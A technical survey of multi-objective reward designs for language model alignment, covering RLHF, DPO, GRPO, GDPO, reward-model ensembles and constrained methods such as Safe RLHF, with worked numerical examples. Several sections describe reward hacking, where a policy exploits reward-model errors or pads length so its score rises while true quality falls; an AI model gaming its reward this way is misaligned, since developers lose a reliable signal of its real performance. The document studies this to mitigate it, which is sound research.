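# Reward-model ensembles and multi-objective reward designs for language model alignment: the approaches of 2024 compared

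## Why a language model is trained on more than one reward

Reward-model ensembles and multi-objective reward designs train a language model against several scores at once. Both grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. A single score may be wrong, and it may combine qualities that people want in different proportions. Five main ways of using several scores emerged in 2023 and 2024, and they do not all address the same problem.

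### From comparisons to a trained policy

The raw material is a comparison: a person reads a prompt x and two responses, and picks the better one. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), came out of the older GPT-3 by this route. To turn picks into numbers, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response y has a hidden score r(x, y) and

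P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

If two responses to a prompt have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change it. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, which makes the scores of several reward models harder to compare.

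A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that returns a single number, or score. Training adjusts the model so that the probability computed from its scores is as high as possible for the responses people preferred. Besides human preferences, *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) lists AI judges, hand-written rules and tools such as compilers as sources of reward.

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, written π, and treat it as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Its starting point, π₀, has normally already trained on examples of good responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual objective:

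maximise: expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, weighted by β, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

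π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal model's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(x), which makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is too much to compute for a real language model, so developers approximate the optimum in other ways, four of which recur throughout the literature.

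Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score higher than expected. It clips each update so that no single step moves the policy far. A value model, another network about the size of the policy, estimates the expected score. This network takes up memory and is hard to train because the reward usually arrives only at the last token.

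Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and measures each reward against the others:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns rewards of 3, 3, 5 and 5 into −1, −1, 1 and 1. Rewards of 3.9, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.1 become the same values, because the division removes the size of the gap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes the resulting bias towards prompts whose responses barely differ in correctness.

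Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the closed form above for r and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. Since only the gap between two scores matters there, Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute straight from the comparisons, with y₊ the preferred response, y₋ the rejected one and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

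loss = −log σ( β log[π(y₊ | x)/π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x)/π₀(y₋ | x)] )

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the policy and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy's parameters. The KL divergence of the resulting output distribution from the starting model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. Only the reward model needs training, but every answer requires n samples.

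### When the score rises and the quality falls

These methods push the model towards whatever the reward signal favours, including its mistakes. In reward hacking, the policy exploits errors in a reward model, so its score rises while true quality does not. Many papers call the result overoptimisation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points to a shift in the data. The reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but training steadily moves the policy's responses away from that set, where the reward model is more likely to make errors.

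Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of the responses throughout training, and human labels in that quantity are too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher in each pair as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, by PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the policy's gold score as optimisation proceeded.

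The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and a and b for constants that depend on the proxy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at a distance d = a/(2b) from the starting policy. At twice that distance, the policy is no better than when it started, however high its proxy reward. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000 before checking it at n = 60,000, so it counts as a prediction. Larger proxy models and more training comparisons reduced the decline after the peak, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

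In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score that a policy could reach at a given KL distance from the initial policy. Its effect was like that of stopping training early. They warn that this could depend on their settings. If it holds, it bears directly on the use of several reward models, because the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward model without correcting its faults.

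The experiment measures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but cannot detect a mismatch between the labels and what people want. Within that limit, the finding has held up well. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced it qualitatively with openly available models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended it to DPO and related algorithms. With GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, the reinforcement-learning curve fitted with half the error of a quadratic one. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* took up the still unresolved question of how much KL distance a given number of comparisons can support.

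### Error or choice

Developers use more than one reward model for two different reasons, which an example helps to distinguish. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Help me to lower my taxes". A helpful but harmful reply suggests tax evasion, while a harmless but unhelpful one suggests moving to a country with lower taxes. The table adds two more replies and invented scores from 0 to 10, with three reward models for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

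| Reply | Helpfulness, model 1 | Helpfulness, model 2 | Helpfulness, model 3 | Helpfulness, average | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: hide part of your income | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Deductions: claim these legal allowances | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Emigration: move somewhere cheaper | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Padding: a long, tidy list of tips, most of them for another country | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

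Sometimes three reward models estimate the same quality, such as helpfulness, and one scores a padded list far higher than the others do, perhaps because it has learned to reward length. Whether the list helps has a right answer, which more human judgements would settle. The disagreement is therefore a sign of error, and it is sensible to distrust the high score.

The three helpfulness models give advice on tax evasion a 9 because it would lower the user's taxes, while the harmlessness model gives it a 1. Neither score is a mistake, so more data will not bring them together. Averaging the three helpfulness scores is a statistical way to estimate one quantity, but averaging helpfulness with harmlessness requires a judgement about how much each should count.

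Both kinds of disagreement turn up in practice. For each of their tasks Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On the two tasks with human comparisons, the models' accuracy on familiar data varied by less than a percentage point. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked a different winner out of 16 responses more than half the time. (Agreement is weaker evidence, since models can share an error.)

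Anthropic's researchers ran into the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness early. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes policies that were of little use because training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), traced the policies' evasive answers to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasion whenever a request was harmful. So part of the conflict came from how the team collected judgements, and better data could remove that part. The trade-off also looks harsher than it is when a policy never finds replies like the one about deductions, which gives up a little helpfulness and avoids most of the harm.

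It is harder to say how much conflict remains after that. The benchmark *RMB* (2024) found that strong reward models that ranked high on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. On tests where a polished answer is the wrong one, the harmlessness models scored 64% to 74% and the mixed models only 21% to 43%, which Tanwar and Atanasova interpret as interference between the two objectives. But the harmlessness models also scored below 20% on two sets of ordinary instruction-following comparisons, far worse than guessing. They may have preferred whichever answer looked less helpful, in which case part of their lead over the mixed models was accidental. All 54 models were also small.

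Even within one objective, it can be hard to tell annotator error from a difference in preference. Coste and colleagues say that human annotators usually agree 60% to 75% of the time, and they simulate the disagreement by flipping 25% of the labels at random. Some real disagreement surely comes from carelessness, but some annotators may want different things from an assistant. In that case, the apparent noise is a conflict between preferences that the dataset doesn't record.

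### Describing a trade-off

When the objectives conflict, somebody has to specify how much each one counts, usually with a weight vector, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one. If average helpfulness and harmlessness each get a weight of 0.5, evasion scores 5, deductions 7.5 and emigration 6. If helpfulness gets 0.9 and harmlessness 0.1, evasion scores highest, at 8.2.

The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes in which no objective can improve unless another gets worse. The evasion, deductions and emigration replies are on it, but the padding reply is not, because the deductions reply scores higher on both objectives. Published fronts are defined the same way, but they plot each policy's average scores over many prompts instead of the scores of single replies.

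Steerability is how much and how predictably the output changes when the weight vector changes. As the weight on helpfulness rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the best reply in the table is emigration up to 0.2, deductions from 0.3 to 0.7, and evasion from 0.8. A policy that always answered with deductions would be on the front but have no steerability. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) demonstrates steerability in a trained policy with a question about which animals to hunt for fun. The policy lists game animals when all the weight is on helpfulness, adds advice about licences and local law when the weights are equal, and refuses to answer when all the weight is on harmlessness.

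Hypervolume summarizes a front as one number, the size of the region of scores that at least one outcome on the front matches or beats, measured from a reference point. With two objectives, it is the area covered by overlapping rectangles, each stretching from the reference point to one outcome. Measured from (0, 0), the three replies on the front cover 20 + 40 + 2 = 62. Without the "deductions" reply, the area drops to 27, because a good compromise adds a lot to the hypervolume.

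Any error in the scores also carries over into the hypervolume. If helpfulness model 1 alone is used, the padded reply joins the front and the area rises to 81, though no reply has improved. Lee and colleagues checked for this by rescoring finished responses with reward models not used in training. Their own method kept its lead, while the front of a rival method, Rewards-in-Context, collapsed. The hypervolume also depends on the reference point. Lee and colleagues place theirs just below the worst scores in their own comparison, so their hypervolumes are of little use for comparison with figures from another paper.

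### The five approaches

Fixed-weight scalarisation sets the weight vector before training and optimises the weighted sum as a single reward. Limits and non-linear rules stop a high score on one objective from compensating for a very low score on another, for instance by capping the harm a policy may do while it maximises helpfulness. A reward-model ensemble combines several scores for the same objective to address errors in the reward scores, whereas the other four approaches mainly address how to trade objectives off against each other. Merging typically trains one policy for each objective and then combines their parameters or next-token predictions, so the weights can be chosen after training. Preference-conditioned training produces one policy that takes the weight vector as an input and is trained on many different weight vectors.

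## Fixed weights: adding the rewards into one score

Under fixed-weight scalarisation with k objectives and weights w₁ to wₖ, the total reward for a response is

R(x, y) = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + w₂ · r₂(x, y) + … + wₖ · rₖ(x, y)

and training maximises the expected total minus the usual KL penalty.

### The case for a plain sum

The total is a single number, so any method that works with one reward, including PPO, GRPO and best-of-n, works without changes. The exact solution still holds with R in place of r. In the tax example, deductions scores 2.5 points higher than evasion under equal weights, so with β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of deductions against evasion by exp(2.5), or about 12. One training run produces one ordinary model, which takes no more compute to run than a model trained on a single reward.

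The weights also state a price. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.75 and harmlessness 0.25, the policy gains by giving up a point of helpfulness whenever it gets more than three points of harmlessness in return. Anyone who thinks that is the wrong price can object to a specific number. A single reward model trained on overall preferences contains a price too, but nobody can read it off. (Only the ratios between the weights express priorities. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β.)

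A weighted sum may miss some good compromises, and a developer who wants a different trade-off has to train another model. Later sections discuss both problems. A stated weight can also be a poor guide to how much an objective influences training, which is a more immediate problem.

### A reward model for each kind of error

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) applied the weighted sum to answers several sentences long, where a single overall score gives little information about what went wrong. Annotators marked three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable statements; and missing information. The team trained a reward model for each. The relevance model gives every sub-sentence +1 or −1, the factuality model does the same for every sentence, and the completeness model scores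 the whole answer once. PPO received each reward at the end of the text it scored, with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

Narrow questions were easier for the reward models to learn. The completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model. Collecting the detailed annotations took about as long as collecting overall preferences, roughly six minutes per question. On 200 questions, annotators preferred the policy trained on three rewards in 30.5% of cases and the policy trained on overall preference in 24.5%, and called the rest ties.

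That lead is modest, and it does not come only from adding the rewards, because the design also gives the policy more frequent feedback. On a separate task with toxicity as the only objective, Wu and colleagues found that scoring each sentence instead of the whole text cut toxicity from 0.130 to 0.081.

They also varied one weight while holding the other two fixed. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the share of sub-sentences that the relevance model passed from 42.5% to 63.7%. Answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that the factuality model passed fell from 86% to 76%, although factuality kept its weight of 0.5. The relevance model tends to penalise background information, and a policy that leaves out background draws less on its source passages. Without the relevance model, the policy copied so much from those passages that its answers were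 about 75% longer. How well a policy does on one objective therefore depends on the other rewards in the sum as well as on that objective's own weight.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

One set of weights may not suit every prompt. Safety matters a great deal when a question invites a dangerous answer, but hardly at all when somebody wants help with algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that chooses the weights for each prompt.

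ArmoRM first predicts 19 ratings of a response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, with a linear layer on top of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so a policy could have raised them by writing more. To prevent this, the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

corrected rating i = rating i − λᵢ · verbosity

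Each λᵢ is set so that the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This can also penalize answers that are longer because they are more complete.

A small gating network then takes the prompt as input and outputs non-negative weights that sum to one. It learns these weights from ordinary pairwise comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula, so people can inspect them but did not choose them. Because the network's input doesn't include the response, all responses to the same prompt get the same weights, and ArmoRM is still a fixed weighted sum for any single prompt.

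RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. In June 2024 ArmoRM scored 89.0 on it. The conventional reward model that supplied its Llama 3 backbone scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Most of ArmoRM's improvement over the conventional model came from reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat comparisons (65.1 to 76.8), though the larger model scored 87.1 on the chat comparisons. Wang and colleagues' main comparison does not include a version with the same 19 ratings and constant weights, so it is unclear how much the gating network contributed. RewardBench also does not measure how a policy would behave after training against ArmoRM.

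### Reaching the weighted optimum without reinforcement learning

DPO normally learns from comparisons that cover one objective. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended it to a weighted total of rewards in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), needs comparisons for one objective and reward models for the rest.

Suppose the comparisons concern helpfulness, r₁, and a reward model already exists for harmlessness, r₂. Write h(y) for log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], which measures how far the policy has raised the probability of a response. Rearranging the exact solution for the weighted total gives

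w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ = βh + β log Z(x)

and solving for helpfulness gives

r₁ = (1/w₁) · [βh + β log Z(x) − w₂r₂]

As in DPO, Z(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the loss is

loss = −log σ( (β/w₁) · [h(y₊) − h(y₋)] − (w₂/w₁) · [r₂(y₊) − r₂(y₋)] )

The last term is the margin. It tells the policy how much of the helpfulness comparison to discount because of harmlessness.

In the tax example, evasion scores 9 for helpfulness and deductions score 7, so annotators who judge only helpfulness pick evasion 88% of the time. For harmlessness, evasion scores 1 and deductions score 8, which makes the margin −7 when the weights are equal. Over many such comparisons, the loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals the true helpfulness gap of 2. That requires 2β · [h(y₊) − h(y₋)] + 7 = 2, so β times the difference in h is −2.5. The policy therefore moves towards deductions by the gap between the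 weighted totals, 7.5 and 5, even though the annotators usually preferred evasion.

The loss includes both w₁ and w₂, so each trained model is optimized for only one weight vector. A different vector requires another training run, although that run can reuse the harmlessness model. Each run takes fairly little compute. On a safety task, Zhou and colleagues used 4.0 GPU hours per model, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning on the same weighted total. On long-form question answering, the figures were 9.4 and 34.0.

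On the safety task, scored by two existing reward models, MODPO's front was at least as good as that of reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. MODPO also did better than mixing the two sets of comparisons and weighting their DPO losses. The results on question answering are weaker evidence, because the team scored the policies with reward models fitted to the same training data. No human judged the outputs on either task.

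### Stated weights and effective weights

An objective with half of the total weight can have more or less than half of the influence, partly because rewards differ in scale. Several papers of 2026 train models to call software tools with a correctness reward that runs from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With equal weights, correctness can move the total six times as far as format can.

A reward's scale also depends on how many times it is counted. Wu and colleagues' design counts relevance per sub-sentence and factuality per sentence, so an answer with three sentences and six sub-sentences can earn 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 for relevance but only 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for factuality, even though factuality has the larger weight.

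A reward's influence also depends on how much it varies across responses to the same prompt, because training compares those responses with each other. A reward that gives all of them 0.9 has no effect, whatever its weight. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of four responses scored by three rewards, where one reward varies far more than the others and supplies about 91% of the variance of the total.

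Differences in difficulty between rewards are harder to correct for. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped.

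The team then lowered the weight on length to see whether the 7-billion-parameter model would prioritize correctness. Lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only for correct answers made the policy respond more predictably to the weight, but that rule is non-linear and belongs in the next section.

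### Normalising each reward before adding

The usual remedy for differences in scale and spread is to subtract a reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation. GRPO does this only to the total, after adding the rewards. GDPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues, first normalises each reward within the group of responses to a prompt, then takes the weighted sum and rescales it over the whole training batch.

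The smallest example has two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The first response earns nothing, and the second earns either one reward or both. (The figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1, and leave out the final rescaling.)

| The second response earns | Totals | GRPO advantages | Advantages with each reward normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
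| Both rewards | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

When GRPO compares two responses and one earns no reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO normalises each reward before adding them, so each contributes ±0.71, and a response that earns both gets twice the advantage of a response that earns only one.

GDPO can still fail to distinguish responses that earn different rewards. Suppose three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so every GRPO advantage is zero. GDPO's advantages for each reward are not zero, but they are exact opposites, so they cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present this as a case in which GDPO keeps the difference between the responses.

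Dropping the division by the standard deviation would also distinguish totals of 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the policy never learned the output format (0% compliance). Over five runs, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and format compliance from 76.3% to 80.7%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9%.

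On mathematics, they trained three models and tested each on five benchmarks. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons and higher accuracy in 10, while GRPO was more accurate in four. GDPO's largest gain was on AIME with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where it scored 29.4% and GRPO scored 23.1%. With GRPO, correctness also began to fall after about 400 training steps.

Before training, however, the model had scored 29.8% on the same test, with 91.5% of its answers over the limit. So GDPO shortened the answers there with almost no loss of accuracy.

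On programming problems with rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO raised pass rates on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about the same as GRPO's, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs.

### Weights that change during training

Normalising each reward separately can magnify noise. Once a policy has nearly mastered an objective, the remaining differences between responses may be accidental, but dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes them as large as the differences on any other objective. In an example from *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), fluctuations of 0.05 in a nearly perfect reward become advantages of 1.41 and reverse the order of two responses.

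He and colleagues weight each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean over the current batch, so an objective loses influence as its scores converge. This added less than 3% to the time of a training step, while another method that compares the objectives' gradients added at least 159%. However, the ratio depends on where a reward's zero lies, and the zero of a learned reward model is arbitrary. They used rewards with known bounds and acknowledge that learned rewards may need different treatment.

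*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SA-MRPO, which lowers a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. The method multiplies the stated weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range and γ controls the strength of the discount. With γ = 1, a format reward at 95% of its range keeps 5% of its weight, and a correctness reward at 40% keeps 60%. In 15 comparisons with GDPO on mathematics, SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 but exceeded the length limit more often in 10.

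Hu and colleagues keep the weighted sum and change only the number GRPO divides it by. That number normally comes from the variance of the total, which depends on the covariances between the rewards, and a reward with a wide range can dominate these. Their method, CorrGRPO, uses correlations instead, which do not depend on range. All responses to a prompt share a divisor, so the method changes how strongly each prompt affects training but not the order of its responses.

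Density-aware aggregation, from Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, starts from the observation that a reward provides no signal for a prompt when every response gets the same score. Its density is the share of prompts on which the responses differ. The method multiplies the advantages of a less dense reward by

√(highest density among the rewards / density of this reward)

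up to a cap. The main version applies the increase only to responses that score above their group's average. On tool calling, the format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps, against 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. Final accuracy was close to GDPO's, so the benefit was mostly speed.

These methods differ in how they weight an objective that the policy has nearly mastered. Suppose 98% of responses earn one pass-or-fail reward and 50% earn another, with four responses per prompt and all prompts equally difficult. Responses to the same prompt would differ on the first reward for only 8% of prompts and on the second for 88%, so density-aware aggregation would multiply the first reward's weight by about 3.4, if the cap allowed. SAW would cut it to about a seventh of the second's, and SA-MRPO with γ = 1 would cut it to a twenty-fifth. Whether the last few failures deserve attention may well depend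 on whether they are harmless formatting errors or serious safety failures.

The later papers also report new tests of GDPO against GRPO. The table gives the average accuracy of both methods. Benchmarks and settings differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Source | Task and model size | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tool calling, 1.5 billion | 30.2% | 32.8% |
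| Liu and colleagues | Tool calling, 3 billion | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| He and colleagues | Tool calling, 1.5 billion | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| He and colleagues | Tool calling, 3 billion | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Tool calling, 1.5 billion | 48.5% | 50.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Tool calling, 3 billion | 52.6% | 53.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | Programming, 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | Programming, 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% |
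| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Mathematics, 7 billion | 33.2% | 42.6% |

GDPO usually helps a little, sometimes makes no difference, and helped a great deal in one setting where a length reward had badly damaged accuracy. There, the model scored 47.8% before this training, with answers of about 2,200 tokens. SA-MRPO reached 49.9% and SAW 47.4%, both with about 855 tokens. The gap between SA-MRPO and SAW is hardly larger than the variation between training runs, so the ranking of the newer methods is unsettled. None of these experiments used a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

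Changing the weights during training also weakens the argument that a weighted sum is easy to audit. SAW lets developers multiply its automatic weights by their own priorities, so they can still write down the trade-off they intend. But the weights actually applied change from batch to batch, and an auditor would need a log of them.

### Weighted totals in current use

The usual way to train on several rewards is still to add them with constant weights. He et al. call this the prevailing practice and name DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from 2025, among the frontier systems that train on multiple rewards. In a recipe published in 2026, Hu et al. train programming models on seven rewards, with weights of 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for structural similarity to a reference solution, 0.25 for running without errors, 0.20 for speed, and 0.05 each for format, valid syntax and successful compilation.

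Developers still set such weights largely by trial and error. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) trains a model to answer questions in other languages from English sources, with one reward for using the right language and two for correct answers grounded in the evidence. The researchers first set all three weights to 1, then lowered the language weight to 0.5 to stop that reward from dominating early training and drawing the policy away from the evidence.

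## Limits and non-linear rules: protecting the weakest score

A weighted sum trades one reward for another at the same rate, however high or low the scores are. With equal weights, three extra points of helpfulness make up for three lost points of harmlessness, whether harmlessness falls from 10 to 7 or from 4 to 1. Most people would accept the fall from 10 to 7 far more readily, because a very safe reply can lose some safety and still be fairly safe. Limits and non-linear rules build that judgement into training.

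### Switching between two rewards

Meta's Llama 2 chat models used a particularly simple rule, which *Llama 2* (2023) sets out. One reward model scored each response for safety and another scored it for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. PPO then used only one of the two scores:

reward = safety score, if the prompt carries a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

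The team had tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. Before training, it applied a logit function to the chosen scores and standardised them.

With the scores in the tax example divided by 10, the rule ranks deductions first when there is no tag. Evasion gets its safety score of 0.1, while deductions and emigration get their helpfulness scores of 0.7 and 0.2. With a tag, only safety counts, so emigration ranks first with 1.0 against 0.8 for deductions. The rule also compares scores from two different models as if they shared a scale, so a harmless reply with a helpfulness score of 0.05 ranks below an unsafe reply with a safety score of 0.14.

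On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. PPO would reward the other 45% for helpfulness unless their prompts were tagged.

A designer can also make one reward conditional on another. In the GDPO experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers. If correctness and brevity are worth one point each, a plain sum gives a short wrong answer the same score as a long correct one. Under the conditional rule, the short wrong answer gets zero points.

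### A limit turns into a learned weight

Constrained training looks for the highest average of one reward among the policies that keep another reward at or above a limit b:

maximise E[r₁] subject to E[r₂] ≥ b

The usual KL penalty stays in place. To solve the problem, researchers write a single function called the Lagrangian, with a multiplier λ that cannot be negative:

L(π, λ) = E[r₁] + λ · (E[r₂] − b)

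Training alternates between two steps. The policy changes to raise L, and the multiplier changes according to how far the policy is from the limit, with α as the step size:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (b − E[r₂]))

λ rises while the policy breaks the limit, which gives r₂ more weight, and falls towards zero once the policy is safely within the limit. The term λb is the same for every response, so the policy is maximising r₁ + λr₂. Dividing by 1 + λ gives a weighted sum with weights of 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ). Training finds these weights from the limit the developer chooses. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the method to models that also take images, includes this division and updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ above zero.

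Suppose the tax example has a limit of 6 on average harmlessness and no KL penalty. Always suggesting deductions would give an average of 8, so the best policy suggests evasion in two of every seven replies. This lowers average harmlessness to 6 and raises average helpfulness from 7 to about 7.6. The multiplier is then 2/7, equivalent to a weight of 0.78 on helpfulness, which gives evasion and deductions equal weighted totals. A limit on the average therefore permits harmful replies if enough harmless ones offset them.

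### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues used this method to maximise helpfulness under a limit on harm. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and also labelled each response safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) separately than when they gave a single overall preference (62%).

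The rankings and labels together trained a "cost" model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. An extra term in its loss pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. A limit requires a meaningful zero like this, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model lacks.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead and added an adjustable constant to make the limit stricter or looser. They trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, and from the second round they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. The share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators rated the final model much more helpful than the original.

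Each round also used new data and new reward models, so the fall does not measure the benefit of the limit alone. A comparison with fixed weights is more informative. Dai and colleagues trained policies on reward − ν · cost with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. When ν was 0.5 or lower, or 5 or higher, one objective improved at the expense of the other. When ν was 1 or 2, both improved, but less than with Safe RLHF, according to GPT-4's verdicts.

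In theory, the best policy under a limit and a KL penalty is also the best policy for one particular fixed weight, so a perfect optimiser with a fine enough grid of weights would find it. Safe RLHF's lead therefore probably comes from gaps in the grid or from how the weight changes during training.

Later work mostly tries to make the limit more dependable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and replaces the limit on the average with one that must hold with high confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty for breaking the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters.

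Someone still has to choose the limit. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) sets the minimum for helpfulness at the reference policy's average plus 70% of the gap to the average of a policy that greedily pursues helpfulness. If those averages were 2 and 6, the minimum would be 4.8. A relative rule like this works even when the reward's zero is arbitrary, but choosing 70% is as much a judgement about priorities as choosing a weight.

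### Judging every response

Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The Perfect Blend*, applies its limits to individual responses. Its "judges", some of them hand-written rules and others language models, check whether a response meets each requirement. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) formalises CGPO as maximising reward among responses that meet every requirement, while keeping the policy's KL distance from the starting model under a cap. A judge that required a harmlessness score of at least 6 would reject every evasion reply in the tax example, however harmless the policy's other replies were.

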